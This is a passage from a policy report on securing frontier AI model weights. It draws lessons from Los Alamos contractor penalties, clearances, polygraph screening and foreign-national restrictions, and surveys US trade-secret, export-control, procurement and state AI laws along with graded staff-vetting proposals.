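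The university came fairly close to that the next year. An NNSA official testified that it had received only about a third of the $8.7 million available to it for 2004 (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *A Review of Ongoing Management Concerns at Los Alamos National Laboratory*, 2005). The agency withheld a little over $2 million for unsatisfactory operations. It took about $3 million more because of the stand-down, under a penalty clause it had never used before.

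Congress had added fines in 1999, in the same law that created the NNSA. The Department of Energy's *Procedural Rules for the Assessment of Civil Penalties* (2005) set the maximum at $100,000 for each violation of the rules on classified information. By July 2026 the maximum in the Code of Federal Regulations was $187,668, and each day of a continuing violation counted as a separate violation. The department cannot fine individual employees. For certain contractors specified in the law, the fines in any year cannot exceed the fees the department paid them that year, so cutting a contractor's fee also lowers the limit on its fines.

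The nuclear safety rules had protected the University of California even more. In February 2007 the Department of Energy (2007) said that it would have fined the university $1.1 million, then a record, for safety violations at Los Alamos if the law had not exempted the university. For new contracts, a 2005 energy law had already replaced this exemption with a cap on non-profit contractors' fines, equal to a year's fees, according to the Department's *Procedural Rules for DOE Nuclear Activities*.

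After classified papers were found in a subcontractor's home in October 2006, the NNSA proposed fining the university $3 million for five violations. This was ten times what it proposed for the successor contractor and the largest penalty the Energy Department had ever assessed, according to Government Technology. NNSA's *Final Notice of Violation* (2007) confirmed the amount on 28 September. The university chose to seek judicial review but then settled. In December the NNSA announced that the university would pay $2.8 million, give up judicial review and accept responsibility. The university said it would pay out of its revenue from the laboratory contract, the student newspaper Daily Nexus reported, so in effect the government took back part of a fee it had already paid.

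The threat of losing the contract was more serious. The department had tried milder measures first. In 1997 it added a clause to the Los Alamos contract allowing it to end the agreement if the university failed to improve in certain areas. In 2001 the NNSA extended the contract, despite calls for competition, and added requirements on projects, buildings and nuclear safety. GAO found that the corrections were too narrow to prevent problems elsewhere, and by 2002 Los Alamos had new problems with purchasing and property control. In December 2003 Congress required the NNSA to open both the Los Alamos and Livermore contracts to competition when they expired in 2005.

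The contract to run Los Alamos had not been opened to competition in more than 60 years. But the University of California remained a partner in the winning consortium, alongside Bechtel, BWX Technologies and Washington Group International (*DOE fines LANL managers*, Physics Today, 2007). Fees, fines and competition certainly got managers' attention. There is little evidence that they made secrets safer, since the 2004 false alarm and the 2006 case both came after Congress had ordered the competition.

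The security reforms had force only because the government owned the laboratory and was almost its only customer, so a university that lost the contract could no longer run the laboratory.

### Trade secrets, exports and classified work

The law treats a developer's weights as a trade secret and protects them mainly by punishing thieves. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, a person who steals a trade secret to benefit a foreign government can go to prison for up to 15 years. Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has also let owners sue in federal court. Under both laws, information is a trade secret only if it has economic value because others don't know it and its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret.

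A careless company may therefore lose its case against a thief, but nobody will fine it for that carelessness. Passwords, limits on access and confidentiality agreements usually satisfy the courts. These are much closer to the bottom of RAND's scale than to anything that would stop an intelligence service. Neither law will do much to deter a foreign spy who never enters the United States.

Export controls are much more forceful, but they mainly regulate whom a company may give its technology to, not how it guards what it keeps. The government can attach security conditions to an export licence, but only for the transfer that the licence covers. It can also act very fast, as in June 2026, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get licences for two models (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*).

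The National Industrial Security Program, which dates from 1993, is the closest equivalent for private firms to the laboratories' system. A company that needs classified information for government work must get clearances for its premises and its senior managers. It must also prevent foreign owners from influencing the classified work and run an insider threat programme. A Defense Department agency inspects the company. Lockheed Martin and many smaller contractors work under these rules and remain privately owned, so inspections and clearances do not depend on the government owning the site.

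These controls depend on the information being classified, and the ordinary rules let officials classify only what the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. A developer's own weights meet none of those conditions. If the developer trained a special version on secret intelligence reports for an agency, the controls would cover that version but not the commercial model it started from, even if the commercial model were almost as capable and a thief could find it in an ordinary cloud data centre. An agency could close this gap by commissioning a model from the start, but it would have to pay for work that investors now fund.

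### Conditions in government contracts

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence law, already requires the defence secretary to write security standards for the AI systems the department buys and to make contractors follow them. The standards cover weights, training methods and source code, and must address theft. The strictest level, for the most capable systems, must give protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems.

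Section 1513 also requires the secretary to weigh the security benefit against the harm of slowing AI development. Its definition covers AI systems the department acquires and their components. A research model that a developer keeps for itself would probably fall outside the rules, although the case for heavy protection is strongest for such models.

The rules may take years to arrive. Congress set no deadline for putting them into effect, according to *CMMC for AI?* (2026) by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The rules are also supposed to build on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a scheme for checking defence contractors' computer security. That scheme began with a law for fiscal year 2020 and became final only in autumn 2025, when many contractors were still not ready. In August 2026 the Department of Defense suspended the next phase, due to start on 10 November, while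 a task force reviewed the scheme, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026).

Section 6601 of the same defence law directs the NSA to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by states, as Lawfare describes, but companies can ignore the guidance.

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill that would require some contractors to report to the Pentagon on their security. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to disclose who can access their model weights, confirm at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate, and report any theft of weights within 72 hours of discovering it. The bill would leave the security guidance voluntary,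 but compulsory reporting would still be an advance because the government cannot now count on being told of a theft.

Civilian agencies also have a new contract clause, in force since 19 October 2026, but it does not protect the supplier's own secrets. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes the clause's purpose as safeguarding the government data that a language model processes.

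All these conditions are weak because an AI company can do without the contract, whereas the University of California had no other customer for a weapons laboratory. In 2025 the Pentagon signed deals worth up to $200 million each with four frontier developers. At its rate of revenue in the first half of 2026, Anthropic takes in $200 million in a little over two days.

Anthropic has lost most of its Pentagon business over limits on the use of its models rather than over security controls. It refused to drop contract terms that barred their use for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers, according to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that a federal appeals court backed the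 Pentagon's decision to remove the company's models. The Pentagon signed new agreements with eight companies in May 2026, but not with Anthropic.

The Pentagon was willing to use all its buying power, but it did so to settle what it could do with Anthropic's models. As a result, it has less power over how Anthropic guards its weights, since contract conditions do not bind a company without a contract. Nguyen notes that the government cannot easily stop buying from the whole industry, so it cannot threaten to drop every developer at once.

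### The state laws

State laws can bind a company without a contract. The main duties of California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they secure the weights of unreleased models against theft. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, including failing to follow the framework it published.

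SB 53 therefore does more than require disclosure, but the company decides how much security to promise. A developer that promises protection against criminals and delivers it has complied, even if a foreign state could easily get in. A company has to report unauthorised access to its weights as a critical safety incident only if the access leads to death or injury, so it would not have to report a spy who copied the weights and used them without causing either.

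New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, about as much as Anthropic earned every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, imposes disclosure duties from 2027 and requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. No other state had required such audits. If the auditors test the security promises in a company's framework, they will provide the kind of outside inspection that helped at Livermore, where inspectors found faults that the local overseers had missed. Auditors cannot strengthen a weak promise, though, and they may find it hard to judge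 defences against a foreign government without access to secret intelligence about its methods.

Congress may override all three laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), published in September, describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block dangerous models. A power to block releases would not protect a model that its developer never meant to release.

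| Measure | Whom it reaches | What it requires for model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secret law | Any owner of a secret | Reasonable precautions, as a condition of legal protection |
| Export controls | Anyone who transfers controlled technology to foreigners | A licence for the transfer; security only if the licence requires it |
| Industrial security programme | Contractors with classified work | Security, but only for classified models |
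| Section 1513 | AI suppliers to the Defense Department | Security, once the department has written the rules |
| Banks and Gillibrand's bill (not law) | Companies with defence AI deals of $100 million or more | Disclosure of who has access and of thefts |
| Civilian contract clause | AI suppliers to civilian agencies | Nothing directly; it protects government data |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Disclosure of a security plan, and keeping to it |
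| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, from 2027 | Disclosure of a framework and of serious incidents |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers, from 2027 | Disclosure, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |

### RAND's four models

Other industries have also had to find ways to get private firms to pay for security that mostly benefits outsiders. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), looks for lessons in those industries and lists eight sets of American rules, although its text gives the total as seven. The rules cover chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power stations, classified contracts, other sensitive defence information, cloud services for government, health records and payment cards.

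They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. Few of them worked at AI developers at the time, and some federal experts were reluctant to talk during a change of administration.

Mitch and colleagues conclude that any such system needs four elements: a body with the authority and staff to run it, clear security requirements, a way of checking whether firms meet them, and penalties or rewards. Their cases show what happens when one of these is weak. Electricity companies partly ignored their industry's voluntary standards until 2005, when Congress gave the standards body the power to penalise them. The health department lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while reports of data breaches rose. Some scanners used to certify firms that handle payment cards missed known flaws, so firms with serious weaknesses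 passed. The government's authority over chemical plants expired in 2023.

Frontier developers most resemble the chemical plants, because a theft could hurt the public far more than it hurts the company. A developer whose weights are stolen still has its own copy and most of its customers.

Mitch and colleagues outline three systems of rules for AI and a fourth option with no rules. They rate each on how much security it would achieve, how likely firms are to comply, and how burdensome it would be.

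| Model | How it would work | Security | Compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new law and a new institute in the Commerce Department; inspections, government break-in tests, fines, power to suspend operations | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for federal use | Only approved developers may sell to the government; outside assessors check them | Medium | Medium | Medium |
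| Industry certification | Developers agree on common standards and publish who meets them | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Shared intelligence, help with standards, access to government testing and staff vetting | Low | Low | Light |

These ratings are informed judgements. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that too little data is public to show which existing system produces the best security. Their ranking still makes sense, because only the first model can bind an unwilling company, and it is the only one they expect to set requirements strong enough to defend against states.

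By December 2026 the federal government was combining government purchasing with voluntary help, the two options that range from middling to weak. The June memorandum on partnerships fits the self-regulation model almost exactly, and Section 1513 could develop into a form of authorisation for federal use. No federal law set a security standard for every frontier developer.

The first model would copy the most important part of the laboratories' system, an outside body with the power to stop the work, without requiring government ownership. Nuclear power stations already operate this way, as private businesses that must meet federal security rules to keep their federal licences.

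### Whether some weights are already "born secret"

Under one legal argument, at least some models could be controlled without new legislation. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapons as Restricted Data wherever it originates. If a frontier model has learned enough physics to explain how to build a bomb, its weights might contain Restricted Data, and the government could use the Act against anyone who spread the weights.

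Zhang and Henderson, at Princeton, base this argument mainly on *United States v. Progressive*, a 1979 lawsuit that left the government's power unresolved. The writer Howard Morland had worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions from public information and conversations with scientists and Energy Department employees. *The Progressive*, a magazine, planned to publish his article. The department argued that even if the facts were public, nobody had put certain ideas together before, and a judge temporarily blocked publication. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on it.

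A language model also combines public information, so by analogy an answer that amounted to a workable bomb design could be Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson think this is quite likely, but they are more cautious about the weights. If anyone can download a model and extract the design, some or all of the weights might be Restricted Data from the moment of training. If the developer keeps the weights private and filters the answers, perhaps only the answers would be Restricted Data.

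That distinction works for published models but doesn't cover theft, because a stolen copy of a closed model comes without the filters and can be used as freely as a model anyone can download. To protect closed models from spies, the law would have to treat their weights as secret even while the filters work, which goes further than Zhang and Henderson do.

If the weights were Restricted Data, everyone who handled them would need government authorisation, including engineers at cloud companies, and foreign staff could hardly work with them. A developer could try to avoid these restrictions by removing nuclear physics from the training data. The model might then fall outside the Atomic Energy Act but remain just as good at hacking or AI research, the abilities that make it worth stealing.

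Even if a court accepted the argument, the government would not have all the tools it has at Los Alamos. The fines for poor security apply only to companies with an Energy Department contract. The Act's criminal penalties apply to people who communicate, receive or tamper with Restricted Data, and it is not clear that a company does any of these when spies steal from it.

The argument therefore plausibly supports stopping the release of a particular open-weight model, but it gives little support for guarding closed ones. Zhang and Henderson themselves want the government to publish clear thresholds, and they doubt that restricting information is the right remedy if ordinary people can soon get a bomb design from a chatbot.

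### Small firms and foreign rivals

The main objection to compulsory standards is that they would help the largest companies and slow American developers. Mitch and colleagues take it seriously. A company with billions of dollars can build an isolated data centre, while a start-up may have to give up training frontier models. Chinese competitors might not face similar rules. CMMC gives the objection some support, because contractors struggled to prepare even for fairly ordinary computer security requirements.

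The rules need not apply to every developer. Mitch and colleagues would sort developers into tiers by risk. One possible threshold is the amount of computation used in training, and the companies above any sensible threshold are rich.

Aschenbrenner pointed out that a company that tightens security alone falls behind its American rivals. Common rules would also remove this problem. Voluntary schemes cannot, because the company most willing to skimp on security is also the least likely to join.

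Rules that apply to all American developers would not bind their foreign rivals. The American companies would still lose time to Chinese developers, which is a good reason to limit the strictest requirements to the few unreleased models that speed up AI research.

A company's size is a poor guide to whether its models need strict security. All three states use a revenue threshold at or near $500 million, which exempts small firms. It would also exempt a well-funded start-up that had trained a dangerous model but not yet sold anything, even though spies would still have reason to steal that model. Strict security requirements would have to depend on what a model can do, and a small company that built a dangerous model would need either public money to guard it or a larger partner to hold the weights.

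## Screening staff and restricting foreign nationals

Some people must be able to work with a model's weights, no matter who guards them. The weapons laboratories screened people in such positions with government clearances, which examined their past, and polygraph tests, which examined their reactions to questions. They also limited foreign visitors and staff based on nationality. An AI company can lawfully copy much of the clearance process but almost none of the polygraph screening. Limits based on nationality mostly conflict with discrimination law, except where export rules require them.

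### Clearances

An applicant for a Q clearance fills in the SF-86, a government form that covers past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators compare the answers with official records and interview people who know the applicant. An Energy Department official then weighs the findings against written guidelines on foreign influence, money troubles and other weaknesses that a spy service could exploit. Applicants who are refused can ask for a hearing, and the government keeps checking those it approves for as long as they hold the clearance.

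The government built its personnel security system after the Second World War to support document classification and investigate officials' loyalty. The Moynihan Commission's *Personnel Security*, part of a 1990s federal inquiry into secrecy, describes how later directives added layers of rules until some were redundant.

Nobody can count the spies whom clearances kept out or deterred, so the evidence consists mostly of failures. Wen Ho Lee held a clearance, and so did the subcontractor who took documents home in 2006. *Report on Foreign National Involvement at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Wilhelmy, 1999) sets out the view that the Fellows of Los Alamos, a group of its leading scientists, gave in June 1999. They thought the most likely leak was a serious breach by a cleared American. They recalled that, except in the case of Klaus Fuchs, the wartime secrets that reached the Soviet Union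 had first passed from one US citizen to another.

That record is weaker evidence against clearances than it seems, because with very few exceptions only cleared citizens could see classified material, so almost no one else could leak it. The cases prove that clearances miss some people, but not that the laboratories would have been as safe without clearances. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a proposal for how AI developers should document their risks, similarly treats thorough vetting at AI companies as useful evidence of safety, but warns that even the best vetting cannot remove the risk from foreign agents, who are hard to catch.

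A company can copy the SF-86 and the interviews, but it cannot search the intelligence agencies' files. Lying on the government's form is a federal crime, while an applicant who lies to a private employer usually risks only the job. Applicants who find the questions too intrusive can also go to a competitor that does not ask them.

Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, where state law complicates more thorough background checks. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer uses an outside firm's investigative report on a person's background. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission, and let the person request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a nonpartisan organisation that works against economic espionage,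 told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a company should not show candidates the counterintelligence assessments written about them. An employer that investigates with its own staff avoids most of these duties, though it must still hand over certain public records it finds.

Just Security suggests that the government could do the sensitive part of the vetting, using the help that the June 2026 memorandum offers. Officials would keep the intelligence and send the company only a recommendation about access. Congress could also override the state procedures for a few defined jobs. This would solve the disclosure problem, but the company could not check the recommendation and the employee would have no evidence to dispute. If the government vets private employees in secret, it should at least offer them the kind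 of hearing that it gives a physicist who loses a Q clearance.

### Polygraphs and the rarity of spies

A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks yes-or-no questions. The examiner compares reactions to the relevant questions with reactions to control questions, and treats a stronger reaction to the relevant questions as a sign of deception. But a nervous person who is telling the truth can produce the same readings as a liar.

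The Energy Department had long used polygraphs to investigate particular incidents. It first used them to screen staff in March 1999, when it tested about 800 people in high-risk programmes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. The questions covered espionage, sabotage, terrorism, leaks and unauthorised foreign contacts. That autumn, Congress ordered tests for 13,000 people. Energy Secretary Richardson replied in December that 800 would be enough, but the next year Congress required tests for another group. The department later estimated that the programme covered more than 20,000 employees.

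Scientists at the laboratories objected that the polygraph did not work, and the department commissioned a review from the National Academies, published as the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The review committee found 57 studies good enough to use for estimating accuracy, all about specific incidents and most about mock crimes. Tests about specific incidents could tell lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection". Screening was probably less accurate because its questions are vague. For example, a scientist asked whether he has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person may not know.

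The National Research Council illustrated polygraph screening with a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than the research supports. An index of 0.90 means that if one picks a liar and a truthful person at random, the liar's reactions look more deceptive nine times in ten. The examiner can set a low threshold for failing the test, to catch most of the spies, or a high one, to spare most of the loyal staff.

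| Threshold and result | Spies | Loyal employees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold: fail | 8 | 1,598 | 1,606 |
| Low threshold: pass | 2 | 8,392 | 8,394 |
| High threshold: fail | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| High threshold: pass | 8 | 9,951 | 9,959 |

With the low threshold the test catches eight of the ten spies, but only about one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. The reason is the base rate, the share of spies among everyone tested. The test wrongly fails about 16 percent of loyal employees, and because there are 999 of them for every spy, that modest error rate produces far more false alarms than there are spies to find. The chance that someone who fails is a spy is:

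(0.001 × 0.8) ÷ (0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.16) ≈ 0.005

In a police inquiry where half the suspects are guilty, failing the same test at the same threshold would be much stronger evidence of guilt. About five in six of those who failed would be guilty, because 0.5 would replace both 0.001 and 0.999 in the calculation. A polygraph can therefore help investigate a theft and still be nearly useless for finding an unknown spy in a large workforce.

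Raising the threshold cuts false alarms to 39, and one in 20 of those who fail is a spy. But eight of the ten spies pass, and their managers may then trust them more. The National Research Council warned that overconfidence in the test could lead an organisation to relax its other precautions.

The American Polygraph Association, which represents examiners, cites 80 research projects that put accuracy between 80 and 98 percent. Even if the test caught 98 percent of spies and wrongly failed only 2 percent of loyal staff, screening about 10,000 employees to find ten spies would still falsely accuse about 200 loyal ones.

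At a company the size of Anthropic, with about 5,300 employees and the same proportion of spies, the low threshold would flag roughly four spies and 850 loyal employees. Testing fewer people helps if spies are concentrated among them. If 100 employees could access the weights and one were a spy, the test would probably flag the spy, along with about 16 loyal employees. A security team could investigate those 17 people thoroughly, but it would be relying mainly on the investigation, rather than the test, to identify the spy.

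Trained spies may also beat the test. The National Research Council found reason to fear that mental or physical tricks could make a liar appear truthful. An IT World Canada article that quotes the committee's chairman, Stephen Fienberg, gives the example of silently counting backwards. There was also evidence that truthful people may react as liars do if they belong to a stigmatised group or are already under suspicion. That is a serious defect in a test that an employer might give to foreign-born scientists after a spy scandal.

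The committee did think polygraphs could deter misconduct and prompt confessions, as long as people believed they worked. The Energy Department kept the tests for these purposes but stopped most of the screening. Its October 2006 rule allowed a test only for a specific cause, such as signs of an unreported foreign relationship, a particular incident, another agency's requirement or selection for a random counterintelligence check. The department estimated that this cut the number of employees subject to testing to between 2,000 and 2,500. According to the Congressional Research Service, officials could not refuse anyone access because of a polygraph result alone.

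Private employers have even less freedom. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most of them from requiring, requesting or suggesting that applicants or employees take a lie detector test, so a company cannot avoid the ban by calling the test voluntary. The main exception a frontier developer could use is for investigating a specific loss, such as from theft or industrial espionage. The company may then ask an employee to take a polygraph test if it reasonably suspects them and they had access to the missing property. It must explain its grounds for suspicion in writing beforehand, and it cannot dismiss someone for failing or refusing the test unless it has other evidence.

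The Act does not apply to government employers, and it lets certain federal agencies test contractors' staff who do defence or intelligence work. This is why the Energy Department could test the University of California's employees at Los Alamos. An agency might likewise test AI staff on a classified contract, but not everyone who works on a commercial model. AI companies lose little by obeying the Act, because it bans the use of polygraphs that has the weakest evidence behind it and permits the use that has the strongest.

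### Foreign scientists at Los Alamos

In June 1999 Los Alamos had 459 foreign nationals in technical posts, as staff members, postdoctoral researchers or students. They worked only in the unclassified part of the laboratory, so restricting them could protect classified designs only indirectly, by reducing their contact with cleared colleagues who might reveal secrets.

Managers tightened the rules after the Lee case. According to Wilhelmy, the laboratory temporarily suspended foreign nationals from working there, kept some out of their own offices, and declined to renew some postdoctoral researchers' appointments under new criteria. In the autumn, Congress required the Energy Department to complete a background review before admitting citizens of countries on its "sensitive" list.

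The best numerical evidence of the harm this did concerns recruitment. In February 1999 Los Alamos chose five people for its most prestigious postdoctoral fellowships, all of them foreign. Three declined, and the top two told their sponsors that they did so because of the situation at the laboratory. The laboratory could not simply hire Americans instead. An advertisement for a postdoctoral post in nuclear materials drew 24 applicants, none of them a US citizen. The Fellows had a stake in the matter because they depended on such recruits. Five offers are also a small sample, though they went to the people the laboratory most wanted.

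Resentment spread to Asian Americans. Democracy Now!'s *Downloading While Asian* reported that two scholarly organisations had called on Asian American scientists to boycott jobs at federal laboratories. In February 2000 no Chinese graduate student applied for the top fellowships at Los Alamos, although in earlier years ethnic Chinese scientists had typically made up around half of the ten finalists. CBS News reported that an independent task force had found that Asian American scientists at the weapons laboratories widely believed security officials were singling them out by race. In response, Richardson planned to tie part of contractors' fees to how they dealt with racial profiling.

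It is harder to establish how accurate the belief was. GAO examined the laboratories' personnel records and found that promotion rates for minority staff and white women were generally at least 80 percent of the rate for white men. Gaps in the data prevented it from judging whether hiring was equally fair. But a scientist who expects unfair treatment may leave or never apply, even if that expectation is wrong.

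Reviews of the laboratories found damage beyond the loss of foreign recruits. In September 2000 the former senator Howard Baker and the former congressman Lee Hamilton reported that morale and productivity at Los Alamos had been devastated, and that its ability to attract and keep talent was at serious risk. The AIP's *Report Finds Declining Morale at Nuclear Weapons Lab* (2000) quotes them attributing this to a combination of the Lee affair, a recent fire and the search for the missing hard drives. It is unclear how much of the harm came from polygraphs or from limits on foreigners.

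The Commission on Science and Security, chaired by John Hamre, completed its report in May 2002. It concluded that the Energy Department's policies put both security and science at risk, because scientists and security staff no longer worked well together. The two groups disagreed about which information needed protection and how much protection it needed, but the commission met no scientist who thought protecting secrets was unimportant and no security officer who thought scientists should avoid outside colleagues. It recommended using polygraphs mainly for investigations and sparingly for screening. It also wanted laboratory directors to decide how much advance checking foreign visitors needed for unclassified work.

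In *Issues in Science and Technology*, Hamre argued that the department guarded its few secret activities badly because it was also trying to guard the open research around them. He also reported that the share of foreign students among staff at the department's unclassified laboratories rose from 16 to 19 percent between 1996 and 2000, which is evidence against a general flight of foreigners. The harm seems to have been worst at the weapons laboratories, where the crackdown was most severe. According to AIP, the department said it had begun to carry out 39 of the commission's 45 recommendations, but Witkowsky, in *A Report of The Commission on Science and Security*, thought it was too early to measure results.

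A later survey of more than 1,300 academic scientists of Chinese heritage, conducted after the Justice Department's China Initiative, suggests that such suspicion has lasting effects. About a third felt unwelcome in the United States, according to Physics World's *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome*. The survey cannot show how many scientists an AI company would lose, because the respondents worked at universities and people who feel unwelcome do not necessarily leave.

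People who favour restrictions cite a 2022 count by Strider Technologies, which found at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and then gone to do research in China between 1987 and 2021. Fifteen had been permanent staff, and Strider wrote that at least one had held a Q clearance. Members of Congress have also raised the issue. At a U.S. Senate hearing, a speaker said that former Energy Department researchers were helping China to build hypersonic missiles, warheads that penetrate deep underground, and submarines.

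Strider sells intelligence on state-sponsored theft to companies and governments, so it gains when they worry about it. Its count covers 34 years and includes many postdoctoral researchers and visitors who never saw anything secret. Going home to work is legal, and the count does not show whether these scientists took anything beyond their training. The count is good evidence that China recruits from Los Alamos, but it does little to show that excluding foreigners would have protected warhead designs. Some of the scientists might have stayed in the United States if the laboratories had been more welcoming.

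### Foreign talent and discrimination law

Frontier developers depend on foreign researchers at least as much as Los Alamos did, and have no separate unclassified side where they could employ them. Just Security cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. It also cites the Global AI Talent Tracker, from the think tank MacroPolo, in which 38 percent of authors at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. Conference authors are only a rough guide to company staff, but the developers do not publish their own figures.

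If the true share at a frontier developer is close to these estimates, a rule like the one for classified work at Los Alamos, which admits only cleared US citizens, would exclude much of the research staff. A company that imposed the rule voluntarily would probably break the law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, so a company cannot treat Chinese-born Americans as suspects because of where they were born. Immigration law forbids most employers to favor citizens over refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents when hiring or dismissing staff. This second protection does not cover people on temporary work visas.

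Both laws make an exception for security requirements that the government imposes, for example by statute or executive order. A company's own fear of spies does not qualify. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that the checks it used to comply with export law discriminated against workers who were not citizens. Permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum do not count as foreign persons under the export rules, so a company cannot use those rules to justify excluding them.

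### The letter of June 2026

For everyone else, export law treats sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign national in the United States, even in conversation, as a "deemed export" to that person's country. A company needs a licence to do this whenever it would need one to ship the same technology or code there.

On Friday 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied this principle to two models that Anthropic had released that Tuesday, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It told the company it would need a licence to export or transfer them to any destination, or to release them to any foreign person anywhere. *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026) reported that the restriction extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company complied but said the government's reasoning was wrong. According to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest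 AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026), the government imposed the restriction because officials had reportedly found ways to get past the models' safeguards.

Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. Its foreign employees lost access to the company's best products. Two weeks of negotiation followed. On 26 June the government let some American companies use Mythos again (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both models after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Anthropic began to restore access.

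The concern in this episode was what users might do with a model, and an American criminal could exploit any faults in the safeguards as easily as a foreign one. Nobody accused Anthropic's foreign staff of anything. They lost access because export law classifies people by nationality, whether or not nationality is relevant to the danger.

The government also showed that it could ban foreign nationals from a developer's staff overnight and without new legislation. Just Security cites a report by The Information that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models altogether, but industry objections kept the idea out of the June executive order. The decision of 30 June applied only to the two models. A foreign researcher choosing an employer therefore has to consider that another letter could stop their work for weeks. Much the same uncertainty drove the fellowship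 candidates away from Los Alamos.

### Technology control plans

Chip makers, aerospace firms and universities have been subject to the deemed-export rule for decades. To comply, they use technology control plans, which set out in writing who may access controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department expects such a plan to include management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation.

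AI companies would have to change the part on information security. An aerospace firm can log who opened a stored drawing, but an AI model can produce controlled information that nobody has stored, for instance when an employee tests whether an unreleased model can help design a weapon. Just Security therefore recommends logging what employees ask internal models and what the models answer. These logs would help detect misuse, but they would also contain some of the company's most sensitive material and would need protection.

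Just Security would match the vetting to each employee's access. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government lists. Those who query unreleased models or run tests on weapons and hacking would face a review of their ties to certain foreign countries, such as regular travel, business interests and continuing contact with officials. The few who could move raw weights or switch off safeguards would go through something close to a government clearance. Arms export rules already take this approach in some cases. A firm may share certain technical data with foreign employees if it screens them for such ties, and nationality alone does not exclude them.

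Chinese nationals are the hardest case. The licence exceptions for citizens of partner countries do not cover them, so each would need an individual licence for controlled work and would have to stay away from it while the application was pending. The government's policy is to refuse licences for technical data under the arms rules. Just Security proposes keeping these employees out of tests designed to draw weapons information from a model, while letting them use models for other work. This would still restrict staff by nationality, but the law would require it, and it would burden a company far less than the June letter did.

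### The five tiers of the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues give the most detailed version of graded vetting. Their draft standard assigns every job at an AI company to one of five sensitivity levels, based on how close the job comes to the protected models and critical infrastructure.

| Level | Checks and monitoring | What the employee accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1, ordinary company access | Background form; periodic criminal checks and account audits; new screening every 18 months | Standard confidentiality agreement and notice of monitoring |
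| 2 | Similar to level 1 | Similar to level 1 |
| 3 | Closer monitoring | Duty to report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Interviews with the employee and with referees | Notice of travel; joint approval of critical operations |
| 5, custodians of weights | The same interviews; intensive monitoring; new screening every 13 months | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the company |

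The background form is a private version of the SF-86, and the company would check the answers against any sources it can lawfully use. Only people at level 5 could enter the secure areas without an escort. Everyone else, including level 4 staff and outside suppliers, would need a level 5 employee beside them at all times.

This is very close to Hamre's advice to guard the islands, and it suits a company that grows quickly. Anthropic added about 200 people a month between the end of 2024 and September 2026. It could not interview every new employee's former neighbours, but it could do so for the few who will handle weights and let the others start work after simpler checks.

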